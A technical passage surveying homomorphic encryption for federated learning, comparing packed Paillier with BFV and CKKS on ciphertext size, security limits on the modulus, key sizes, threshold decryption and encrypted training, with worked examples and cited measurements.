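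Packing also keeps traffic about the same when the key gets longer, though encryption still takes more time. A 3,072-bit key makes each ciphertext 1.5 times as large as a 2,048-bit key does, but the ciphertext holds 1.5 times as many values. Each encryption takes 2.7 times as long, or 1.8 times as long per value, according to Zhang and colleagues' timings.

### Packing by super-increasing sequences

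Fields don't have to be a whole number of bits wide. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, multiply each gradient by a term of a super-increasing sequence, in which every term is larger than everything the earlier terms could contribute, and add up the products. For N clients and gradients of at most G, the sequence starts with a₁ = 1 and must satisfy

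a_i > (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_(i−1)) × N × G

With 10 clients and whole-number gradients from 0 to 9, no sum can exceed 90, and the smallest such sequence is the powers of 91 (1, 91, 8,281 and so on). If the sums for three parameters are 40, 75 and 12, the packed total is 40 + 75 × 91 + 12 × 8,281 = 106,237. To unpack it, the decryptor divides by 8,281, which gives 12 with a remainder of 6,865, and then divides that remainder by 91, which gives 75 with a remainder of 40.

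Fixed fields are the special case in which every term is a power of two. A sum of up to 90 needs a 7-bit field, so 292 fields fit into 2,047 bits. Using powers of 91 instead fits 314 values into the same space, which is a small gain. Negative gradients have to be shifted above zero first.

Yang and colleagues use a scheme in which every client has its own key and only the server can decrypt the sum, rather than Paillier itself. With 10 clients and 10,000 to 40,000 gradients, it ran about twice as fast as a scheme that encrypts each gradient separately, and its traffic was close to that of unencrypted training. They used a 512-bit prime, which is too short by current standards, so a secure version would be slower. A long update must still be split into ⌈P / s⌉ segments, so the cost grows in proportion to P, as it does in BatchCrypt.

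### Scattered gradients do not pack

Without encryption, clients can save traffic by sending only their largest gradients, a method called sparsification. Jiang and colleagues argue that sparsification doesn't work with packing. Each client chooses which gradients to send, so the third value in one client's ciphertext may belong to parameter 50 and the third in another's to parameter 812. The server could match gradients by parameter before adding them if each had its own ciphertext, but it can't separate packed gradients without the secret key.

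A client that sends its top 10 per cent therefore has to encrypt the values one by one, which in Jiang and colleagues' example makes its update 20 times as large as the complete unencrypted one. With 100 values per ciphertext, packing and sending every gradient produces less traffic unless clients send fewer than one gradient in a hundred. Jiang and colleagues cite sparsification methods that do send so few, reducing traffic by up to a thousandfold without loss of quality. Clients using those methods lose a substantial further saving because they can't also pack.

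The conflict disappears if all clients send the same positions. In *SparseBatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the clients agree on a common list of positions, then pack the gradients at those positions. They also reduce each gradient to its sign, using the Lion optimiser, which already updates the model with signs. Wang and colleagues report that their method needs a fifth of BatchCrypt's computation and traffic and loses less than 1 per cent of accuracy.

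Signs are well suited to packing. If each client writes −1 as 0 and +1 as 1, the sum is the number of clients that sent +1, and four bits can hold it for up to 15 clients. With a 2,048-bit key, one ciphertext then holds 511 signs. Some recent systems reduce gradients to single bits but still encrypt them one at a time. *EdgeDetect* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, does this with 2,048-bit Paillier keys, so each bit becomes a 4,096-bit ciphertext. Its server also holds the secret key, so it could decrypt any single client's update. Mohammad and Bayazıt also encrypt each bit separately in SafeLM. Packing the bits into four-bit fields would shrink an encrypted SafeLM update from 58 GB to about 113 MB, a quarter of the size of the original uncompressed update.

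## Lattice ciphertexts and the bytes each parameter costs, from 2017

With packed Paillier, a client uploads about 5 bytes per parameter but needs a day to encrypt a model with 6.74 billion parameters. With lattice-based schemes, a single processor core can encrypt the same model in one to three hours, but the update usually takes up 32 to 64 bytes per parameter.

Two lattice-based schemes, BFV and CKKS, are common in federated learning. Fan and Vercauteren introduced BFV, which works on exact integers, in *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2012). They adapted it from an earlier scheme by the cryptographer Zvika Brakerski, and the name combines their three initials. Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced CKKS, which works on real numbers, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (2017).

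### How noise hides a message

A ciphertext in either scheme is a pair of polynomials. Each polynomial is a list of N whole-number coefficients, and arithmetic on them keeps only the remainder after division by Q. N is the ring dimension, always a power of two here, and Q is the ciphertext modulus. Polynomials are added coefficient by coefficient. They are multiplied as in ordinary algebra, except that x^N is replaced by −1, so the product also has N coefficients.

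The security of both schemes rests on a problem called ring learning with errors. Somebody picks a secret polynomial s with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, a random polynomial a, and a noise polynomial e with small coefficients, and then publishes a together with

b = a × s + e

The noise protects s, which anyone could otherwise find by solving linear equations. Nobody knows an efficient way to find s from the noisy equations when N is large, and b looks like another random polynomial. A little noise is enough. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 as a very common choice, while Q often has more than 30 digits.

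Since b looks random, it can mask a message. To encrypt a polynomial m, the key holder multiplies it by a scale Δ, which lifts it above the noise, and computes

c₀ = −a × s + Δm + e and c₁ = a

Decryption computes c₀ + c₁ × s. The two products cancel, which leaves Δm + e.

A tiny example with N = 2, Q = 10,000, Δ = 100 and s = 1 − x shows how the server adds two updates. Coefficients above 5,000 stand for negative numbers.

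1. The first client encrypts the values 3 and 5, written as 3 + 5x. It picks a = 4,217 + 8,830x and the noise 2 − x, and gets c₀ = 7,255 + 5,886x.
2. The second client encrypts 4 and −2. With a = 6,052 + 1,391x and the noise −3 + x, it gets c₀ = 2,954 + 4,462x.
3. The server adds the two ciphertexts, which gives c₀ = 209 + 348x and c₁ = 269 + 221x.
4. The key holder computes c₁ × s = 490 − 48x and adds c₀. The result is 699 + 300x.

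The correct sums are 7 and 3. CKKS divides by 100 and returns 6.99 and 3.00, with the leftover noise as an error in the last digit. BFV divides by 100 and then rounds to the nearest whole number, so it returns exactly 7 and 3.

Clients usually encrypt with a public key instead, which is an encryption of zero. Each client multiplies the key by a fresh random polynomial with small coefficients, then adds its scaled message and more noise. The ciphertext is the same size as before but noisier. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) gives (2N + 1)B as an upper bound on the total noise in a fresh ciphertext when no single noise coefficient exceeds B. With the paper's value of B = 19.2 and N = 8,192, the bound is about 315,000.

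### Slots and coefficients

The example put each value directly into a coefficient, but CKKS normally encodes values in N/2 places called slots. The client finds a polynomial that takes the desired values at certain fixed points, scales it by Δ and rounds the coefficients to whole numbers. The points are complex numbers in N/2 mirror-image pairs, and the value at one point of a pair determines the value at the other, so the client can choose only N/2 values freely.

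With N = 4 and Δ = 100, a client can pack the values 3 and 5 into the polynomial

400 − 71x + 71x³

The polynomial equals about 299.6 at (1 + i)/√2 and about 500.4 at (−1 + i)/√2. Dividing by 100 gives 2.996 and 5.004. Two real values fill a polynomial with room for four coefficients, and rounding has already added a small error before encryption.

The advantage of slots is that values are multiplied separately. Multiplying slots containing 3 and 5 by slots containing 4 and −2 gives 12 and −10. If the same numbers are stored as coefficients, polynomial multiplication mixes them, so (3 + 5x)(4 − 2x) becomes 22 + 14x when x² = −1. *OptiPrime* (2026), a system for running neural networks on encrypted data, uses the simpler coefficient encoding anyway, which leaves many coefficients in its results without useful data.

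In federated averaging the server doesn't multiply one update by another, so it has no need for slots. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues leave out the slot step and place N values in each ciphertext. The server can still multiply a whole update by a single number, such as a client's averaging weight, since this affects all coefficients equally. (A client could also keep the slots and put a second real value into the imaginary part of each one, which would again make room for N values.)

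BFV holds N values with either encoding. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) lists N slots for BFV, each holding a whole number modulo t, the plaintext modulus, and N/2 slots for CKKS, each holding a complex number. Clients that use BFV have to quantise their gradients first, as they do with packed Paillier, and t has to be large enough for the sum. But a sum that is too large wraps around within its own coefficient and can't spill into the next value, so BFV needs no padding bits.

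### Four log Q bits per parameter

The size of a ciphertext follows from its structure. It has two polynomials with N coefficients each, and a coefficient takes log Q bits, where log means the logarithm to base 2:

ciphertext size = 2 × N × log Q bits

With N/2 slots, each parameter therefore takes up

(2 × N × log Q) / (N/2) = 4 log Q bits

The ciphertext size per parameter doesn't depend on the ring dimension N, because doubling N doubles both the size of each ciphertext and the number of values it holds. Coefficient encoding fits N values into the same ciphertext, which halves the size per parameter to 2 log Q bits.

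Software usually builds Q as a product of primes that each fit in a 64-bit machine word, so it can compute with ordinary processor instructions. A typical set-up has N = 8,192 and two words per coefficient. One ciphertext then takes 2 × 8,192 × 16 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes).

| | CKKS slots | Coefficient encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Values per ciphertext | 4,096 | 8,192 |
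| Bytes per parameter | 64 | 32 |
| Expansion over 32-bit numbers | 16 | 8 |
| Expansion over 16-bit numbers | 32 | 16 |

The 16-fold expansion has three causes. The second polynomial doubles the size, much as the randomness in Paillier does. Slots double it again, because N/2 values take up N coefficients. The remaining factor of 4 comes from using a 128-bit coefficient for a 32-bit number.

Measured sizes are close to this, including the 266 KB ciphertexts of Jin and colleagues. *Pack* (Zuo, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured expansion factor of up to 17.3 with CKKS.

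CKKS is more compact than Paillier only when each Paillier ciphertext holds a single value. Packed Paillier needs less than a twelfth of the 64 bytes per parameter that CKKS takes here. Clients that switch from packed Paillier to CKKS at these settings have more traffic but faster computation.

### Why Q cannot shrink freely

Since only log Q affects the size per parameter, shortening the modulus is the obvious way to reduce traffic. The modulus must still leave room for the noise, the message above it, and any multiplications. For addition alone, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues approximate its length as the number of noise bits plus a number that depends on the precision.

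In CKKS, the decrypted error is the noise divided by the scale Δ. With 10 clients and N = 8,192, the noise in the sum is typically around 1,000 and at worst about 3 million. A scale of 2^30 then gives a typical error of one millionth and a worst case of 0.003. At 2^20, the typical error is 0.001, as large as many gradients. The modulus Q must also exceed Δ times the range of the sum. The sum of ten values between −1 and 1 ranges from −10 to 10, so a scale of 2^40 needs a modulus of about 45 bits. Zuo and colleagues cut the modulus so far that the average error in their test reached 0.17, and model training diverged.

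*Noise.* BFV returns exact results only while the noise stays below a limit. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, give this condition for a fresh ciphertext:

(2N + 1)B < Q / (2t) − t / 2

Adding ciphertexts from 10 clients can make the noise 10 times as large. If each client sends 16-bit values, their sum needs 20 bits, so t is about 2^20. With N = 8,192, the condition then requires a 43-bit modulus.

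The last term of the condition also requires Q to be larger than t², so BFV needs roughly two bits of modulus for every bit of precision once t is large. CKKS doesn't have this restriction. In two examples from Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, a 92-bit modulus gives 46 bits of precision in BFV and 80 in CKKS, while a 42-bit modulus gives 21 and 30. Gradients rarely need more precision than that, so the choice of scheme has little effect on the size of an update if both use coefficient encoding.

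Some protocols add noise to hide the error in a decrypted CKKS result, because that error contains information about the secret key. An attacker who knows both the exact and the decrypted values can use the difference to recover the key. In the basic round, the server never sees a decrypted sum. If the clients share their decrypted results with it, or decrypt jointly with several keys, they may have to add noise much larger than the error. For about 20 bits of precision with 32 clients, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needed a 120-bit modulus with such noise, and a 42-bit modulus with their own protocol, which avoids it.

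Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. If Δ is 100, the value 3 becomes 300 and an averaging weight of 0.25 becomes 25. Their product is 7,500, which represents 0.75 at a scale of 10,000. CKKS then divides the ciphertext by 100, a step called rescaling, which restores the original scale but also makes the modulus Q 100 times smaller. Q must therefore start with an extra log Δ bits for each consecutive multiplication. Earlier schemes that computed with scaled numbers this way needed a modulus whose length grew exponentially with the number of consecutive multiplications. Cheon and colleagues designed rescaling to make this growth linear.

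A sample set of encryption parameters from Bossuat and colleagues allows seven consecutive multiplications with a scale of 38 bits. Its log Q is 307, with 40 bits for the final result and about 38 for each multiplication. Each model parameter packed into a slot takes up 4 × 307 / 8 = 153.5 bytes, and each multiplication accounts for 19 of them.

Addition alone needs only about 45 bits per coefficient, which fit in one machine word. The second word in the 256 KiB example leaves room for one multiplication, which the server needs only if it applies the averaging weights itself. If all clients count equally, they can divide the sum after decryption, as in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). With one word per coefficient, each parameter takes 32 bytes with slot encoding or 16 bytes with coefficient encoding.

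Shortening the modulus further saves no space in software that stores whole words. The 42-bit modulus of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consists of two primes, so storing each coefficient as two 64-bit words would take 128 bits, about three times what it needs. The client therefore has to pack the bits tightly before sending them.

### Security ties N to log Q

Clients can't choose N independently of Q, even though N drops out of the formula for size. The noise stays the same size whatever the modulus Q, so a larger Q makes the noise proportionally smaller and the secret easier to find. A larger N offsets this because the attacker has to work out more unknown coefficients.

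Bossuat and colleagues estimated how much computing the best-known attacks need, and in December 2024 they published the largest safe modulus for each N. The limits below are for 128-bit security, meaning an attack takes at least as much computing as trying every key of a 128-bit cipher. They assume secret coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. The last column gives the result of the 4 log Q formula for a modulus at the limit.

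| N | Largest log Q | CKKS slots | Bytes per parameter at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26 bits | 512 | 13 |
| 2,048 | 53 bits | 1,024 | 26.5 |
| 4,096 | 106 bits | 2,048 | 53 |
| 8,192 | 214 bits | 4,096 | 107 |
| 16,384 | 430 bits | 8,192 | 215 |
| 32,768 | 868 bits | 16,384 | 434 |

The limit on log Q roughly doubles when N doubles, at about one bit of modulus for every 38 coefficients. A designer therefore starts with the precision and the number of multiplications, works out log Q, and takes the smallest N that allows it. A 120-bit modulus is too long for N = 4,096, so it needs N = 8,192. For addition alone, a 45-bit modulus fits N = 2,048. The smallest ring in the table is of little use for public-key encryption of gradients because worst-case noise in a 26-bit modulus leaves fewer than 10 bits for the message, even with a single client.

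Many programs and papers give 218 bits as the limit for N = 8,192, a figure from the *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, which a community of researchers and companies adopted in 2018. *FedSHE*, a federated learning system based on CKKS, uses the standard's limit of 438 bits for N = 16,384, where the newer table allows 430. Bossuat and colleagues call the old parameters "somewhat outdated" because attacks have improved since. The reduction is less than 2 per cent at N = 8,192, so it affects only systems that use nearly the whole allowed modulus. When Bossuat and colleagues surveyed the libraries SEAL and OpenFHE, both still took their limits from the older tables.

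Higher security levels lower the limits much more. At N = 8,192, the largest modulus is 147 bits for 192-bit security and 114 bits for 256-bit security. The two-word set-up uses a 120-bit modulus, so it would need a larger ring for 256-bit security, though the ciphertext size per parameter would stay the same.

These limits are estimates and may fall if somebody finds a better attack. Bossuat and colleagues dropped a separate table for quantum attackers because existing estimates suggest that quantum computers would speed up the relevant attacks only mildly.

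### Time per parameter

Encrypting and decrypting require polynomial multiplication, which software does with the number-theoretic transform, a version of the fast Fourier transform for whole numbers. The transform converts each polynomial into N values, so that two polynomials can be multiplied value by value. It takes about N log N steps, or roughly 106,000 for N = 8,192. Multiplying every coefficient of one polynomial by every coefficient of the other would take N² steps, or 67 million.

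An update in slots fills P / (N/2) ciphertexts. If each takes a fixed number of transforms, the total is proportional to

P / (N/2) × N log N = 2P log N

For a given N, the work grows linearly with P. N itself has only a small effect, since log₂ N rises from 13 to 14 when N goes from 8,192 to 16,384. A longer modulus takes more work because the client repeats the transforms for every machine word. *FedSHE* reports consistent test results, with slower operations at the same N and security level when more consecutive multiplications were allowed.

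Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed updates with 16,384,000 parameters on a single processor core. Their protocol with BFV took 2.56 seconds to encrypt an update with N = 2,048 and 2.53 seconds with N = 4,096. Doubling the ring size N halved the number of ciphertexts from 8,000 to 4,000, but each ciphertext took about twice as long to encrypt.

They also timed a conventional public-key version with N = 8,192, a 120-bit modulus and N values per ciphertext, similar to the example above. A client took 6.45 seconds to encrypt its update with BFV and 12.61 seconds with CKKS, or 0.4 to 0.8 microseconds per parameter. CKKS was slower partly because the extra masking noise required a scale too long for one machine word. Packed Paillier took about 13 microseconds per parameter in Zhang and colleagues' tests, on an older machine with 16 virtual processors. The server does even less work, because adding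 ciphertexts takes no polynomial multiplication. It added the BFV updates of all 32 clients in 2.44 seconds.

The next table extends these rates to a model with 6.74 billion parameters. For slots, it doubles the encryption time, because the client needs twice as many ciphertexts. The upload times assume the transatlantic connection of 15.6 MB per second.

| | Packed Paillier | Lattice, coefficient encoding | CKKS slots |
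|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | 34.5 GB | 216 GB | 431 GB |
| Encryption | about a day | 0.7 to 1.4 hours | 1.5 to 3 hours |
| Upload | 37 minutes | 3.8 hours | 7.7 hours |

The client spends most of this time encrypting if it uses packed Paillier, and waiting for the network if it uses a lattice-based scheme. More processor cores can't shorten the wait for the network.

### When slots stay empty

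The figure of 4 log Q bits per parameter holds only for full ciphertexts, so the actual number depends on how a client divides its update among ciphertexts. *FedSHE* describes the 2018 standard's maximum of 16,384 values per ciphertext as an obstacle to encrypting large layers, and splits those layers into segments.

For example, a common version of the small image model LeNet-5 has five layers with 156, 2,416, 48,120, 10,164 and 850 parameters. All 61,706 parameters take up 241 KiB as 32-bit numbers. The table compares three ways to pack the parameters into slots, with two machine words per coefficient. A ciphertext takes up 256 KiB in the smaller ring and 1 MiB (1,024 KiB) in the larger one.

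| | N = 8,192 (4,096 slots) | N = 32,768 (16,384 slots) |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters in one list | 16 ciphertexts, 4 MiB | 4 ciphertexts, 4 MiB |
| Each layer separately | 18 ciphertexts, 4.5 MiB | 7 ciphertexts, 7 MiB |
| Weights and biases of each layer separately | 23 ciphertexts, 5.75 MiB | 12 ciphertexts, 12 MiB |

With a single list, the encrypted update is the same size in both rings, 17 times as large as the unencrypted one. Splitting the model into ten pieces raises this factor to 24 in the smaller ring and 51 in the larger one. A client that encrypts the last layer's ten biases separately with N = 8,192 sends 256 KiB, or about 26,000 bytes per parameter. By contrast, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix fills exactly 4,096 ciphertexts in the same ring.

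## Key sizes, shared keys and server-side multiplication

Some keys in a lattice-based scheme are larger than a ciphertext, but their size depends only on the ring dimension N and the modulus Q. A client that trains a hundred times as many parameters sends a hundred times as many ciphertexts but uses the same keys.

### Four kinds of key

The *secret key* is the polynomial s, with N coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Each coefficient fits in two bits, so the key takes 2N bits.

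*Public key.* An encryption of zero, so it is as large as a ciphertext: 2 × N × log Q bits.

*Relinearisation key.* The server needs this key to multiply two ciphertexts. A ciphertext (c₀, c₁) decrypts as c₀ + c₁s, so the product of two decrypts as

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s²

The product has three polynomials instead of two. The relinearisation key encrypts s² under s, which lets the server fold the third polynomial into the other two. But the third polynomial has coefficients as large as Q, and they would multiply the noise in the key until it swamped the message. The server therefore splits the polynomial into D pieces with smaller coefficients, called digits, and the key contains one encryption for each digit. These encryptions use a modulus with w extra bits, which also keeps the noise down. The size is

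2 × D × N × (log Q + w) bits

*Rotation keys* let the server move values from one slot to another. Each has the same structure and size as a relinearisation key, but the server needs a separate one for each distance it moves values.

None of these formulas depends on P. The table gives two examples at 128-bit security, with a 64-bit word for each prime in the modulus. The shallow example is the two-prime set-up from the previous section, with one extra prime and two digits for the evaluation keys. The deep example has N = 32,768 and twelve 56-bit primes, enough for about eleven consecutive multiplications. Its evaluation keys use three extra primes and four digits.

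| | Shallow (N = 8,192) | Deep (N = 32,768) |
|---|---|---|
| One ciphertext | 256 KiB | 6 MiB |
| Secret key | 2 KiB | 8 KiB |
| Public key | 256 KiB | 6 MiB |
| Relinearisation key | 768 KiB | 30 MiB |
| One rotation key | 768 KiB | 30 MiB |
| Rotation keys for all powers of two | 9 MiB (12 keys) | 420 MiB (14 keys) |

With keys for all powers of two, the server can rotate by any distance in several steps. Single-step rotations are faster, but each distance needs its own key, and keys for a hundred distances would take about 3 GB in the deep example. The key holder can roughly halve the size of public and evaluation keys by sending a short seed in place of their random polynomials.

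The clients usually send the keys once, before training starts. In the shallow example, all the keys together take up about 10 MiB. That is more than twice the 4 MiB of an encrypted LeNet-5 update, but only about 0.002 per cent of the 431 GB update for 6.74 billion parameters. (A Paillier key is tiny, but its length sets the size of every ciphertext.)

The server doesn't need relinearisation or rotation keys for federated averaging. It adds ciphertexts polynomial by polynomial, and a ciphertext multiplied by an unencrypted averaging weight still has two polynomials.

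### The risk of one shared key

If one client gives the server the shared secret key, the server can decrypt every client's updates, including those it stored in earlier rounds. The updates are equally exposed if someone steals the key, and in a system with 32 clients, it could be stolen from any of them. Each client also needs a private connection to the server, because any other client that intercepted its upload could decrypt it.

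Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their system uses a shared key by default. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider a shared key the simplest and most efficient choice if nobody colludes. Hospitals that know each other and have signed contracts may be willing to assume that nobody will collude.

### Splitting the key among the clients

In a threshold scheme, no single party ever has the complete secret key. The version that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use as their baseline works like this:

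1. *Secret keys.* Each client i picks its own secret polynomial s_i.
2. *Collective public key.* All clients use the same random polynomial a. Each publishes −a × s_i plus a little noise. The sum of these is a public key for the secret s₁ + s₂ + …, which nobody knows.
3. *Encryption and aggregation.* The clients encrypt with the collective key, and the server adds the ciphertexts as usual.
4. *Partial decryption.* Each client multiplies the second polynomial of the encrypted sum, c₁, by its own s_i, adds noise and publishes the result, h_i.
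5. *Combination.* Somebody adds all the h_i to c₀. The secret parts cancel, which leaves the scaled sum and some noise.

This example uses single numbers instead of polynomials, with Q = 10,000 and a scale of 100. Two clients each have the secret 1, so the combined secret is 2. The encrypted sum is c₀ = 2,061 and c₁ = 4,321. Each client multiplies c₁ by its secret and adds noise to get its partial decryption. The first adds 12 and publishes 4,333, and the second subtracts 9 and publishes 4,312. The total is 2,061 + 4,333 + 4,312 = 10,706, or 706 after subtracting Q. Dividing by the scale gives 7.06, close to the correct sum of 7. Without the noise, anyone could find a client's secret by dividing its partial decryption by c₁.

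The server can no longer decrypt anything with the help of just one client. If it colludes with all the clients but one, it can still subtract their updates from the sum to get the remaining client's update, and no encryption scheme prevents this.

### What joint decryption costs

Each partial decryption is one polynomial, half the size of a ciphertext. Every client has to produce one for each ciphertext in the sum, so its total upload per round rises from ⌈P / s⌉ × c bytes to

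1.5 × ⌈P / s⌉ × c bytes

Whoever combines the results receives K × ⌈P / s⌉ partial decryptions from K clients, where s is again the number of values per ciphertext. Unlike key sizes, this number grows in proportion to P. In the version above, if one client goes offline before step 4, the others cannot decrypt. Other threshold schemes need only a certain number of the clients to take part.

The noise in step 4 also adds substantial overhead. It has to hide the error in the decrypted sum, because in CKKS that error can reveal the secret key. Cryptographers used to think BFV was safe because it rounds the error away, but in 2024 two groups showed that attackers can cause incorrect decryptions that reveal the key.

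The usual defence is for each client to add "smudging" noise, large enough to hide the original noise completely. Its standard deviation is typically 2^64 times as large, which adds 64 bits to the modulus. For 32 clients, N = 8,192 and 20-bit values, the worst case breaks down as follows:

| Part of the modulus | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary noise in the sum | 28 |
| Smudging noise from one client | 64 |
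| Adding the smudging noise of 32 clients | 5 |
| The message | 21 |
| Total | 118 |

This is why Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needed a 120-bit modulus for their threshold version.

In some multi-key designs, clients choose their keys without joint set-up, and ciphertexts grow during aggregation. Client i encrypts with its own secret s_i and random polynomial a_i, so the decryptor has to remove a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … from the sum. The server can't merge the different a_i, so the encrypted sum from K clients has K + 1 polynomials instead of two. With 32 clients, each download would be 16.5 times as large as with a single key. If all clients use the same a, the terms combine into a × (s₁ + s₂ + …), and two polynomials are enough.

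### Removing the noise instead of hiding it, September 2026

Jin and colleagues benchmarked a threshold version of their system with two parties. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested joint decryption with 32 clients and proposed a cheaper protocol, in which each client encrypts with its own secret key:

1. *Set-up.* The clients exchange random polynomials over private connections. Each ends up with a polynomial r_i, and all the r_i add up to zero.
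2. *Encryption.* The clients derive the same random a from a shared seed. Client i computes b_i = −a × (s_i + r_i) + Δm_i + e_i, where m_i is its update and e_i is noise. It sends b_i and keeps a copy of e_i.
3. *Aggregation.* The server adds all the b_i, and the r_i cancel.
4. *Partial decryption.* Client i computes h_i = a × s_i − e_i + f_i, where f_i is fresh noise of ordinary size.
5. *Combination.* The sum of all the b_i and h_i is the scaled sum of the updates plus the fresh noise.

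The clients subtract the original noise in step 4, so they don't need smudging noise to hide it. They can subtract it because a client that encrypts with a secret key knows all the noise in its ciphertext. With a collective public key, some of the noise comes from the other clients.

The r_i protect the individual updates. If they were left out, anyone could add a client's b_i to its h_i and get Δm_i + f_i, the client's update with a little noise. The r_i add the term −a × r_i to this sum, which makes it look random. The clients need a new a for each ciphertext in the update and must never reuse it in a later round.

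The table compares the two protocols for 32 clients and 16,384,000 parameters. The traffic figures follow from the modulus sizes, assuming the client packs the bits tightly. The times were measured on a single processor core and cover one client's encryption and decryption plus the server's additions.

| | Threshold scheme | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 120 bits | 42 bits |
| Encrypted update, per client | 492 MB | 86 MB |
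| Partial decryptions, per client | 246 MB | 86 MB |
| Joint decryption, BFV | 28.8 s | 2.1 s |
| Joint decryption, CKKS | 37.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Total time, BFV | 37.7 s | 6.1 s |
| Total time, CKKS | 53.0 s | 6.4 s |

Most of the time saved is in decryption, where generating and adding the very large smudging noise is slow. The encrypted update shrinks by a factor of 5.7. Its size halves because clients send one polynomial instead of two, and the shorter modulus accounts for the rest of the reduction. At 5.25 bytes per parameter, the update is about as compact as packed Paillier.

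Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate that ciphertexts shrink by a factor of 13 to 16 at 5 bits of precision, about 8 at 20 bits and 3.3 at 128 bits. The factor measured in tests is lower than their 20-bit estimate because the estimate doesn't account for BFV requiring a modulus larger than t², and because the CKKS version had 30 bits of precision instead of 20.

The setup takes each client about 14 milliseconds with 32 clients and less than a second with 512. If different clients take part each round, they could repeat the setup every time, but a client that drops out mid-round would still block decryption. The protocol works only for sums and averages and assumes that everyone follows it.

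### When the server has to multiply

In Jin and colleagues' system, the server multiplies each encrypted update by an unencrypted weight, whereas in NVIDIA FLARE the clients apply the weights themselves. With the same encryption library, aggregating three clients' updates to a model with 1.66 million parameters took 3.99 seconds in Jin and colleagues' system and 2.83 seconds in FLARE. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the server-side multiplication.

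Multiplying two encrypted values requires larger ciphertexts and keys. The server must do this if the weights are encrypted too, or if it trains the model under encryption. Each consecutive multiplication requires a longer Q, and a longer Q needs a larger N for security. Evaluation keys grow even faster than ciphertexts because they also need more digits. In the deep example above, a ciphertext is 24 times as large as in the shallow one, and an evaluation key is 40 times as large. The upload per parameter rises from 64 to 384 bytes.

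Neural networks also need rotations, because their layers add up products from different slots. Suppose the server has multiplied four inputs by four weights, leaving the products in four slots. It rotates a copy by two slots and adds it to the original, then rotates a copy of the result by one slot and adds it to that result. Every slot now contains the total. Larger layers take more rotations and usually more rotation keys.

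Eventually the modulus is too short for another multiplication, and *bootstrapping* makes it longer again. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a fresh ciphertext with the same values. This takes many multiplications, so Q and N have to be large from the start. Clients that share the key can instead refresh a ciphertext by jointly decrypting it under a random mask and encrypting it again. This works with a much shorter modulus but requires an exchange of messages each time.

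### Training on encrypted weights

Encrypted aggregation lets every client see the combined model, which can reveal other clients' data. *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) keeps part of the model encrypted throughout training, so neither the server nor the clients can read that part. The clients do the multiplications on encrypted weights, and the server only adds the encrypted gradients.

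To limit encrypted computation, HADES trains two networks side by side, one encrypted and one unencrypted. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of input features that vary most. The encrypted network learns from those combinations, and the unencrypted network learns from the rest. HADES then averages the two networks' outputs to train the encrypted one. Encrypted arithmetic can't compute common activation functions such as the sigmoid, so HADES uses polynomials to approximate them. For a network with n layers, each training step takes 4n − 2 rotations and 3n + 1 multiplications of two ciphertexts.

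The tests used CKKS with N = 8,192 and six levels of multiplication, and refreshed the weights after each update. The table shows the results for ten clients and ten passes over the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features each. The encrypted network had no hidden layer, so it had ten weights per feature.

| Encrypted features | Encrypted weights | Images per client and update | Time per update | Full training |
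|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,560 | 1 | 0.313 s | 4.3 hours |
| 128 | 1,280 | 2 | 0.301 s | 2.1 hours |
| 64 | 640 | 4 | 0.294 s | 1.0 hour |

All three settings exactly fill the 4,096 slots of one ciphertext. The software rounds the ten outputs up to 16, a power of two, so multiplying features, outputs and images per update gives 256 × 16 × 1, 128 × 16 × 2 and 64 × 16 × 4, which all equal 4,096. Encrypting fewer features shortens an update only slightly, because operations on a ciphertext take the same time whether its slots are full or empty. With one image per update, going from 256 features to 64 saved only 23 per cent of the time. Most of the gain comes from using the free slots for more images, which reduces the number of updates.

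The 0.313 seconds come to about 120 microseconds per encrypted weight. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needed less than one microsecond to encrypt a parameter for aggregation, though on a different machine. A client in federated averaging also encrypts each parameter only once per round, after training on many examples.

These times are probably too low for a secure system. Kaynak and colleagues give a precision of 64 bits. If that is the size of each level, the modulus has about 450 bits, while the limit for N = 8,192 at 128-bit security is 214 bits. A modulus that large would need N = 32,768 to be secure.

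Encrypting fewer features also protects less. Kaynak and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the unencrypted gradients and scored their similarity to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.11 with 256 encrypted features and 0.26 with 64. Accuracy on MNIST was 94.99 per cent, compared with 95.00 per cent for an ordinary unencrypted network. The accuracy figure comes from a simulation without encryption, and the simulated network had a hidden layer of 64 units that the network used for timing lacked.

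### Fine-tuning a language model on encrypted activations

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, consider fully encrypted training too costly for large language models at present. They encrypt the activations instead, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Their protocol is for a single data owner without a powerful graphics processor. The server has the public weights of the base model, and the client keeps its low-rank adapters to itself. At each large weight matrix W, they do the following:

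1. The client rounds its activations to 8 bits, encrypts them in blocks of 2,048 and sends them.
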